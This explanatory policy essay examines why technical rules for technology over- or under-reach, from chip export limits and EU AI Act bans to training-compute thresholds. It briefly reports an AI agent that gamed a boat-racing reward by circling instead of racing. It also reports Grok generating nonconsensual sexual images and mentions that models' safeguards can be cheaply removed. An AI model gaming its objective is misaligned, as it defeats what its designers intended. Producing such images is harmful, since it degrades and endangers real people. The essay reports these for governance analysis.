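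Whether the treaty was under-inclusive depends on its aim. If the aim was to prevent surprise nuclear attacks from space, it failed to cover an important weapon, the missile that spends less than one orbit in space. If the aim was to stop countries from keeping nuclear weapons permanently overhead, that missile is closer to an ordinary ballistic missile, which also travels through space and which the treaty did not ban. The article takes the first view, and the Soviet advantage it describes was real. But the negotiators may have agreed to the words "in orbit" because both sides could accept them.

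### Chips built to fit under the line

Companies can design products around a technical limit. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China, to make it harder to train powerful models there. The rule relied on technical specifications, including how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia modified its leading A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800, which were still very useful for training AI models.

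This was legal, and predictable for a company in Nvidia's position. A manufacturer can see from a published number exactly what it may sell, and that certainty is what makes bright lines attractive. It then sells buyers the most capable chip the wording allows, so if the wording fails to cover some dangerous chips, those chips will be sold.

The Commerce Department announced a revised rule covering the A800 and H800 on 17 October 2023. The department waived the usual 30-day wait, and the change took effect in less than a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around the limit again, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The first redesign, though, had stayed on sale until a year after the original rule. Nvidia then designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, and in 2025 the government required a licence for that too.

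Updating the rule faster would not close every gap. A limit on shipping chips doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting time on the same chips in another country. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* also expects the chip limits to become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, as the supercomputer limit did. They would cover too much once comparable chips are freely available abroad, and too little once better training methods let developers build powerful models with chips the rule doesn't cover.

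How long a repair took depended heavily on who had to agree to it. One agency could close the A800 gap within a week of announcing the change. The new computer formula first needed the agreement of the forty countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, and then a report to Congress. The gap in the Outer Space Treaty lasted twelve years because the country benefiting from it had to agree to close it.

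### Do these cases show that technical rules usually fail?

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, groups most of these cases under one idea, "governance misspecification", which occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that doesn't achieve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI safety research, where misspecification means that a system does what its designers rewarded instead of what they wanted. In one experiment, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming that it would finish the course to get them. It scored more by driving in circles, collecting the same bonuses and crashing into other boats. The article compares a law's purpose to what the researchers wanted, and its proxy to the points.

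Misspecification is narrower than over-inclusion or under-inclusion. By the article's definition, a rule is misspecified only when its errors defeat its purpose or cause serious problems of their own. Schauer's speed limit is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, but it is still well specified because it makes roads safer with little downside.

Two more of the article's cases fit Schauer's observation that officials find it easier to narrow a rule than to extend it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer "without authorization", which, read literally, could make it a crime to check social media at work against company policy. Prosecutors brought some cases of this kind, but courts eventually interpreted the wording more narrowly. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 put royalties and copying limits on digital recorders, but its definition of a digital recording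 left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. The music industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied songs from computers. The court recognised that ruling for the company would make the Act largely ineffective, but it still did so because it would not extend the definition.

The idea is useful for describing how a rule fails. But the article also claims that rules for new technologies are "often" misspecified, and its evidence can't support that. The six historical rules it discusses were chosen because they went wrong, though it calls them representative. A limit that works for thirty years produces few lawsuits or Senate hearings and is easy to overlook, so the six failures could come from a pool of ten rules or ten thousand. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to list every technical limit that a legislature passed in some period, before looking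 at what happened to them, and then judge each one.

Some of the six cases are also debatable. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids distributing technology made to decrypt copyrighted works. One of its architects said they had aimed it at "black boxes", physical devices for piracy, and courts later applied it to free software that did the same job. The article treats this as a drafting failure, partly because banning computer code raised questions about free speech. But if the purpose was to stop piracy, the broad wording kept the law useful when pirates stopped using boxes. The supercomputer limit is also a mixed case, since its seven increases partly show that someone was maintaining it.

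There is much better evidence for a narrower claim, that a fixed limit on something that improves exponentially will reach ordinary products, on a date we can calculate from the rate of improvement. If a limit starts at ten times the power of an ordinary computer, and ordinary computers double in power every eighteen months, they will cross it in about five years. This calculation doesn't depend on how many other rules succeeded, and it is a reason to worry about fixed training-compute thresholds too. Exponential improvement doesn't explain Nevada's mistake, which the drafters could have found by checking their definition against the cars already on sale.

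## Where do bans on categories of AI use misfire?

Use bans misfire mostly because of how their drafters describe the forbidden purpose, since they set no numerical threshold that faster computers could overtake. The best-known examples are in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025. They include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and indiscriminately copying faces from the internet to build facial-recognition databases. Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that Article 5 forbids practices rather than the technology itself, so the same software can be legal in one setting and illegal in another.

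Each ban applies only when all of its conditions are met. One condition is who is acting. A "provider" develops an AI system and puts it on the market, while a "deployer" uses one under its own authority. The definition of a deployer, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. Another condition is the act, which can be selling the system, supplying it for first use or using it. The other conditions cover what the system does, sometimes where it does it, and any exceptions.

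Every extra condition in a ban spares some harmless systems but gives harmful ones another way to fall outside it. For example, Article 5 bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" lets detectives use software to help weigh real evidence. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), software that predicts which districts will have burglaries also falls outside the ban, but the ban can apply once the software uses a district's score to profile someone who lives there. The ban on face databases doesn't cover voice recordings, although a voice can identify a person too.

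### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban. The technology may not work, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and employees and students are in a weak position to resist intrusive monitoring by people with power over them. These reasons would justify somewhat different bans. Unreliability is as much a reason to ban emotion recognition at a border crossing as in an office. The concern about power would remain even if the technology worked, and an accurate system could be worse than an inaccurate one.

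The Commission's guidelines work through many examples, and the outcome often turns on a single condition.

| System | Banned? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger from their voices | Yes | They are at work |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger from their voices | No | Customers are not at work |
| Software infers a worker's mood from how she types | Yes | Typing rhythm is biometric data |
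| Software infers mood from what a text says | No | Text is not biometric data |
| A broadcaster counts how often its newsreaders smile | No | A smile is an expression, not an emotion |
| A shop's camera concludes that an employee is unhappy | Yes | Unhappiness is an emotion |
| A camera warns a driver who is getting tired | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| An employer's software looks for burnout | Yes | The medical exception doesn't cover it |
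| A student chooses a language app that reads emotions | No | No school is involved |
| A school requires its students to use the same app | Yes | A school is involved |

The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, which is data drawn from a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of walking. In its guidelines, the Commission still limits the ban to systems that use such data, to match the Act's definition of "emotion recognition system". On this reading, an employer could run every email and chat message through a language model to look for resentment, and the ban wouldn't apply, though data-protection law might. For anyone worried about employers' power, that is a large gap, and it grows as language models get better at understanding text. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still decide that the ban covers text.

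The ban leaves out fatigue and pain, which sensibly keeps devices that wake dozing lorry drivers legal. But the Commission excludes fatigue in general and mentions accident prevention only as an example, so an employer who ranked warehouse workers by how tired they looked would seem to escape the ban too. The Commission is stricter about relabelling. An employer can't avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude", and counting smiles becomes illegal once the employer uses the count to infer how people feel.

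The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use covers only certified medical devices, and safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't count. An employer may not measure workers' stress in general, but may do so where a lapse of concentration would be dangerous, such as around hazardous chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the results to judge anyone's performance. Systems that help autistic employees, or make a workplace more accessible to blind or deaf people, can qualify as medical.

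Burnout detection is probably the most useful application the ban puts at risk. The ban serves its purpose when employers see the results, because a manager who learns that someone is close to burnout might pass them over for promotion. A tool that showed its results only to the worker would raise much less of that worry, but the guidelines don't exempt it. They do let a call centre use emotion recognition to train its staff, if the personnel department never sees the results and they have no effect on anyone's job. The same condition would justify allowing a private burnout tool, provided the tool worked.

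The most controversial harmful systems that the EU AI Act's bans miss are those used on migrants. In 2025 the European Commission asked the public whether Article 5, which contains the bans, needed changing, and several respondents wanted it to ban emotion recognition in migration. The Commission declined for now in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It had seen no evidence that the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which apply to emotion recognition outside work and schools, would fail to protect people. Those rules weren't yet in force, so such evidence could hardly have existed. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act's main protection for most migrants subjected to emotion recognition is a duty to tell them that the system is in use.

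The bans have also had very little enforcement to learn from. They applied from February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, and in May 2026 governments were still choosing the authorities that would enforce them. Most of the member states consulted saw no need to amend the list of bans, largely because they had no practical experience of it. The errors described here were therefore found by reading the law and the guidelines, and a regulator's first decisions could make some of them larger or smaller.

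### Intimate images and child abuse material

The newest bans in Article 5 began with a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. In the winter of 2025–26, users discovered that it would digitally undress people in photographs. European Newsroom, citing CNN, reports that they made at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January alone, often of women or minors. The EU could investigate X under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, but that law doesn't cover a stand-alone "nudification" app that is neither a platform nor a search engine, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*.

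The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to simplify it, without including a ban on such images. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and the European Parliament both added one in March 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that lawmakers called it a moral and legal "red line" when they reached a deal in May.

The final text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). One ban covers realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing them in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both apply in three situations:

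- A provider supplies a system whose intended purpose is to make the material.
- A provider supplies a system that can foreseeably and repeatably make it, without significant technical modification, and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
- A deployer uses any system for the purpose of making it.

A ban on purpose-built systems alone would have been easy to apply, but it would have missed Grok, which xAI did not build to make sexual deepfakes. It would also have missed ordinary face-swapping apps, which AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* names as another source of these images. The regulation's second situation covers general-purpose systems. A regulator first asks whether an ordinary user could repeatedly get the banned images from the system. If so, the provider needs safeguards that reliably prevent this, and must correct misuse that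 people report. The regulation's suggested methods are removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A system would not become illegal just because one user got past a good filter.

The words "reasonable and adequate" make this part of the ban a standard. The preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. This standard can keep up with technology much better than a fixed list of filters could, but providers have to guess what it requires, as Kaplow would predict. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect. The law firm Cooley notes that systems already on the market get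 no exemption.

The drafters took some care to avoid over-inclusion. Providers may still develop the technical capability. The ban on intimate images leaves out cartoonish pictures, images of unidentifiable people, and medical images made with the patient's consent, or without it in an emergency when the patient can't consent. Someone may brighten an existing nude photograph or change its background, as long as the edit doesn't expose more of the person or alter the sexual activity shown. A company could sell a system designed to make nude images if it reliably checks that the person depicted has agreed. A nervous provider may still set its filter much wider than the law requires and block, say, breast-cancer education, because the fine can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover and the law contains no matching penalty for blocking too much.

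The gaps are more troubling. Many of the Grok pictures that caused the outcry replaced women's clothes with bikinis, and the regulation's preamble excludes partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts, so the ban would still allow a good number of them. It also wouldn't cover a teenager who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photograph for his own amusement, because someone acting in a purely personal capacity is not a deployer. Criminal law may still punish him, and the ban can stop the company that supplied the app.

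Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. That total includes search results left over from deleted pages. They found manipulated images still online for eight members, all women. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification app. These sites generate nothing themselves, so the researchers want the ban to cover them, along with the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, so much will depend on what counts as "significant technical modification".

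Shultz and colleagues also found that most of the harm comes from small, often offshore sites, on which a large fine may have little effect. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) says that national authorities are the main enforcers. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

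### When a ban stops people from testing for the harm

British law made it a crime to create or possess child abuse images, with no clear protection for AI developers or child-protection charities that wanted to test, before a model's release, whether it could produce them. The law was over-inclusive because a test that revealed this capability would itself create illegal images, so the ban discouraged testing that could help prevent the crime.

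In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to deal with this. It would let ministers authorise particular testers to check a model's safeguards without committing an offence. These could include AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images. Because the exception would cover only authorised testers, an offender caught with images couldn't rely on it by claiming to have been doing research.

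The EU's regulation handles testing differently. Its ban on abuse material doesn't apply where national law gives someone a defence for acting with a legitimate right, and the preamble counts testing a system's compliance with the ban as acting with such a right. Whether a tester is protected may therefore vary by country. The ban on intimate images of adults has no matching exception, but testers can use photographs of people who have consented.

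### San Francisco's phones and borrowed searches

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. Supporters worried about the police and other agencies tracking residents. The ordinance forbade departments to obtain, retain, access or use the technology. The city then realised that this wording covered the iPhones it had issued to employees, which unlock by scanning the owner's face, although nobody had meant to ban them.

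That December, Tom Simonite and Gregory Barber reported in Wired that the city had amended the law to let departments have products that include facial recognition if they critically needed the other features and had no workable alternative. The amendment fixed the expensive part of the mistake, which was having to replace the phones. Staff still couldn't use the face scan, so they had the minor nuisance of typing in passcodes.

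San Francisco police got around the city's ban on facial recognition by asking outside agencies to run searches. Douglas MacMillan reported in The Washington Post in May 2024 that they had requested at least five since 2019, none of which produced a match. In Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, officers received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring police department and appeared to get matches from some of them.

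San Francisco's ordinance also covered information that a department requests from someone else's facial recognition system, so it was not under-inclusive on this point. Officers made such requests anyway, and a police spokesman told the Post that the requests broke the city's rules. Routine audits or penalties might have helped, but better wording wouldn't have helped much because the ordinance already covered the requests.

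### Illinois and AI therapy

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Nobody may offer or advertise therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The law does not cover religious counselling, peer support, or self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

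Whether the ban covers a chatbot depends heavily on how its maker describes it. Devi Shastri of the Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an app built for mental health support, had blocked users in Illinois, with a message saying that the law had left the unregulated chatbots it targeted free to cause harm. Another app, Earkick, had changed its chatbot's description from an empathetic AI counsellor to a chatbot for self-care. ChatGPT and other general chatbots stayed available because their makers don't market them as therapy, although a great many people use them for emotional support.

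The ban removed a product that was at least designed for distressed people and left them with products that weren't. It also makes no allowance for evidence. In a Dartmouth College trial published in March 2025, 210 adults with mental health problems either used a specially built chatbot called Therabot or joined a waiting list, and the Therabot users' symptoms improved significantly more. Researchers monitored the conversations, so the trial doesn't show that an unsupervised product would be safe, but a company with much better evidence still couldn't offer its chatbot as therapy in Illinois.

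People may reasonably assume that something sold as therapy meets a therapist's standards, and the law sensibly stops companies from exploiting that assumption. Earkick's change of wording is a success if the law is meant to ensure honest labelling, but an evasion if it is meant to keep vulnerable people from relying on chatbots.

The EU has no similar ban, but its rules may also treat chatbots differently depending on how they are marketed. In its 2026 review, the European Commission notes that a chatbot marketed as treating a mental health condition would probably count as a medical device and face strict controls, while one presented as a wellbeing tool might not. The EU's bans on harmful manipulation may cover the worst cases, and the Commission plans to monitor the rest.

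### The case for leaving out exceptions

More exceptions could fix most of the over-inclusion in these examples, but exceptions also attract abuse. If the EU allowed emotion recognition for employees' wellbeing, every seller of mood-monitoring software would have a reason to call it a wellbeing product, and an inspector would struggle to prove otherwise. Earkick changed its description soon after the law made a product's description legally relevant. The Commission therefore has a good reason to read the medical exception narrowly, even though this denies some workers a useful tool.

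This argument is much stronger against exceptions that depend on someone's stated aim than against those that depend on something an inspector can check, such as whether a tester's name is on a list or whether the personnel department can open a file. San Francisco's exception for phones gave the police little new opportunity to track anyone, because using the face scan remained illegal.

Defenders also argue that banning a practice does some good by declaring it unacceptable. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the intimate-image ban, told Kitson's outlet that AI "must never be used to humiliate, exploit or endanger people". A clear statement like that can influence app stores, investors and schools before any regulator acts. There is a little evidence for this in San Francisco, where five known requests in about four years is not many for a big-city police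 force. Most officers may have respected the ban even though breaking it seems to have had few consequences. The true number could be higher if some searches went unrecorded.

A ban mostly changes the behaviour of people who care about following it, so whether it helps depends on what people who ignore it still offer. The public loses almost nothing when a law-abiding company stops selling a nudification app, because these apps have few good uses. But if a law-abiding company withdraws a mental health app, its users may turn to a less carefully designed one.

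## How well does training compute pick out dangerous models?

A training-compute threshold is based only on how much computation a developer used to train a model, not on what anyone intends to do with it. Officials give extra attention to any general-purpose model above the threshold, but under the main laws passed so far, the developer may still release it.

### What happens at the line

The EU sets two thresholds for training compute, which the European Commission explains in its *General FAQ*. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can produce language, images or video normally counts as "general-purpose", so its provider must document it and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce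 its risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft.

Three American states set their threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. California's SB 53 requires developers above the threshold to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The largest developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, copies California's definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, becoming the first state to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress also uses 10^26,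 according to Maldonado.

These duties are fairly light. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would have barred the largest developers from building or running a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A developer could have complied by filing a form and paying a fee, even though the provision was worded like a ban.

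New York came closest to a prohibition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of RAISE, forbade large developers to release a frontier model if that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The law used compute to define which models it covered, then barred the release of those that failed the unreasonable-risk standard. The 2026 amendments replaced the whole text with disclosure and reporting duties.

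### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the most careful defence of compute-based lines in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They start from "scaling laws", the finding that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as training compute increases. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if misused.

Training compute is less closely linked to particular abilities than to general capability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, gives the example of arithmetic in early versions of GPT-3. The smaller versions scored close to zero, then scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from how people score the tests. Either way, a regulator who knows a model's training compute can guess roughly how capable it is overall, but can't tell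 whether it has just acquired a particular dangerous skill.

Compute is also easy to estimate in advance. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 1,000 A100s running for a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 to reach 10^26. Real training runs need more, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A company planning such a project knows before it starts whether it will cross the line. If the company rents the chips, their owner can confirm roughly how much compute it used without seeing the model.

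Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold excludes universities and most small companies. Other measures work less well as a first check because testing a model's capabilities requires a finished or nearly finished model, and counting its users is possible only after release. SB 53 directs the officials who review its definitions to favour ones that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, but outsiders often struggle to determine it.

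### Two models on the wrong sides of the line

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter.

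Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives the same figure. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. Only part of this model works on any given token, which amounts to 37 billion parameters, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

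6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most standard tests, even though its training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and Llama's was almost four times the threshold.

Both models are now out of date, but a slightly later pair comes from Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It thinks o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, probably took less than 10^25, though o4-mini is much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the figure for o4-mini, because the company hasn't published the inputs. The leading closed-model companies haven't published these inputs for their models since then either, so it is hard to name a pair from 2026 with confidence.

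This secrecy also makes it harder to tell which models cross the line. When a developer gives too little information, Epoch usually estimates compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the method gives a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side of California's line. Epoch counted 33 models above 10^25, plus another 22 that it thought were below but couldn't rule out.

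Even the developer has to decide what to count, because there is no agreed way to measure training compute. The EU includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, for example, while researchers' estimates usually cover only the main training run. Heim and Koessler think such details matter little when compute in large training runs is growing about fourfold a year. That's fair for a model far above the line, but for one just below it, at 9 × 10^24 operations, the choice of what to count could determine whether the rule applies.

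### More and more models above the line

When President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold in 2023, no known model had reached it. The first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will follow, under three scenarios for investment and competition.

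| Scenario | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 |
| Median | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 |

Even in the conservative scenario, where spending on the largest computing clusters levels off once those under construction are finished, the model count grows sixfold in three years. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 will cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 above it by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it hadn't committed to doing so.

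Maldonado treats this growth as over-inclusion, since legislators drew the line to catch a handful of systems. Whether she is right depends on the law's purpose. SB 53's opening findings describe a need to track "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind them. For that purpose, covering the two-hundredth model to cross 10^26 is a mistake. But if the purpose is to watch models that could help someone carry out a massacre, the two-hundredth may belong under the law as much as the first. A model that could help someone attack a power grid in 2025 will be just as capable in 2030, though the grid may be better defended by then. According to the same findings, models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and California may then need another law.

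Some models on Epoch's list are much clearer cases of over-inclusion. The list includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, though Epoch labels its judgement on them speculative. People can use them to make harmful fakes, but a video generator won't give anyone step-by-step help with growing a virus. Aramco Metabrain AI, built by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, is also just over the EU's line at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3.

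### Capable models below the line

Better algorithms cause the opposite error. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that improved methods are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a result that once took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about two and a half years, and the state laws no longer cover the model that achieves it. The estimate is a few years old, and the rate may have changed. DeepSeek-V3 needed less than a tenth of Llama's compute five months later. That is far faster than the average, partly because Meta had chosen a simple design that uses every parameter for every token.

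The number of models above the compute threshold is growing, while the models below it are becoming more capable. Raising the threshold would reduce over-inclusion but increase under-inclusion, and lowering it would do the reverse. Heim and Koessler accept that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it.

Developers can also use less compute by building on existing models. In distillation, they train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which takes far less compute and teaches it much of what the larger one learned. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that distillation and similar methods can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. A model that would have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch might then take 5 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. This is under-inclusion, because the smaller model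 may be just as dangerous as the one it replaces.

New York's legislature tried to close this gap. The original RAISE Act also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the two figures the Act used to define an ordinary frontier model, then $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, and the clause could have covered models at half the EU's threshold. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed both the clause and the $100 million condition.

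The clause would have been hard to apply. It covered a small model only if the model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the large one, which takes testing and judgement to establish. Officials would also have had to trace the source of the training data, which often includes text from several models. New York dropped the clause, which made its rule simpler and consistent with California's but removed its only explicit protection against this kind of error.

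Another method is to take a trained model, add parameters and continue training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this "model expansion" reduces training compute by 20% to 76%. A 76% reduction would bring a project from 4 × 10^25 FLOP down to 9.6 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold.

Developers can also use less compute in training and more when the model answers questions, which is called inference. A reasoning model such as o4-mini writes out long chains of thought before it answers, and a user can have a model produce many attempts and pick the best. None of these laws counts inference compute towards the threshold. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually replace about 99% of training compute. In mathematics and coding, they think 100,000 to a million times more can replace 99.9% or more.

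Judging by the numbers, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could sometimes perform like one trained with 10^26 if someone pays for very expensive answers. The expense would ruin an ordinary chatbot business, but it would be much less of an obstacle to someone who needs only a few answers, such as a state weapons programme or a gang looking for one flaw in a bank's software. The threshold can therefore miss a model that is dangerous only when someone pays more per answer than most people do.

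### Changes made after training

A model can become more dangerous after its developer has measured its training compute. The developer, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can fine-tune it by training it further on selected material. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the original compute, and at most about 14% among the cases they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. They also cite research finding that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

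They would nevertheless count only the main training run, because the scaling laws describe that run, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and different people may fine-tune the same model many times. They made this argument just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Developers of reasoning models do much more training after the main run, so leaving it out now looks less sensible. California, New York and Illinois all count fine-tuning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model.

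Compute thresholds mostly miss changes made to a model by people other than its original developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. California counts someone as a frontier developer only if they used or intend to use more than 10^26 operations themselves. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that Biden's executive order count fine-tuning once it passes 15% of the original compute, because they found a measurable gain of about 2% in general performance at roughly that level.

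The EU's one-third threshold and the 15% threshold both protect the many small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes. But neither would catch someone who removes a model's safeguards, because training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes very little computation. A threshold low enough to catch that person would also cover almost everyone who adapts a model for any reason.

Narrow models also fall below the compute threshold. Epoch looked for models in biology, audio and game-playing above 10^25 FLOP and found none. A specialised tool for designing proteins could be more useful to a weapon maker than a general chatbot trained with a thousand times the compute. Biden's order therefore set a separate, much lower threshold for biological models. The state laws would not cover such a tool even if it were enormous, because they apply only to models that can do a wide range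 of tasks.

### A poor judge but a useful filter

In the best-known critique of these thresholds, published in 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that compute is a poor proxy for risk, that small models often outperform much larger ones, and that any fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. In a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, she adds that compute thresholds "completely" ignore many techniques that greatly improve a model's performance without adding to its training compute. The examples above largely support her argument.

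Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they want regulators to use it only to choose which models to look at first. The safety measures a developer must take would then depend on tests of what those models can do, and regulators could lift any early precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

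In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill with a 10^26 FLOP threshold, partly because he doubted that the law should look at compute instead of a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold. Shortly after the veto, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that without a compute threshold, regulators would have to make every developer run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which would hurt small companies most. In mid-2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP but only 33 above 10^25, so a regulator using the higher threshold instead of the lower one could skip about nine tests in ten.

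This answers over-inclusion convincingly, but the filter, like any trigger, still misses dangerous models below the line. How much that matters depends on whether governments want early warning or containment. The article points out that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so a new danger will probably show up there first. A government that tests only the leading models can therefore learn that AI has begun to help with bioweapons and have some time to prepare. But if it wants to keep that help away from everyone, it most needs to catch the cheaper models that follow.

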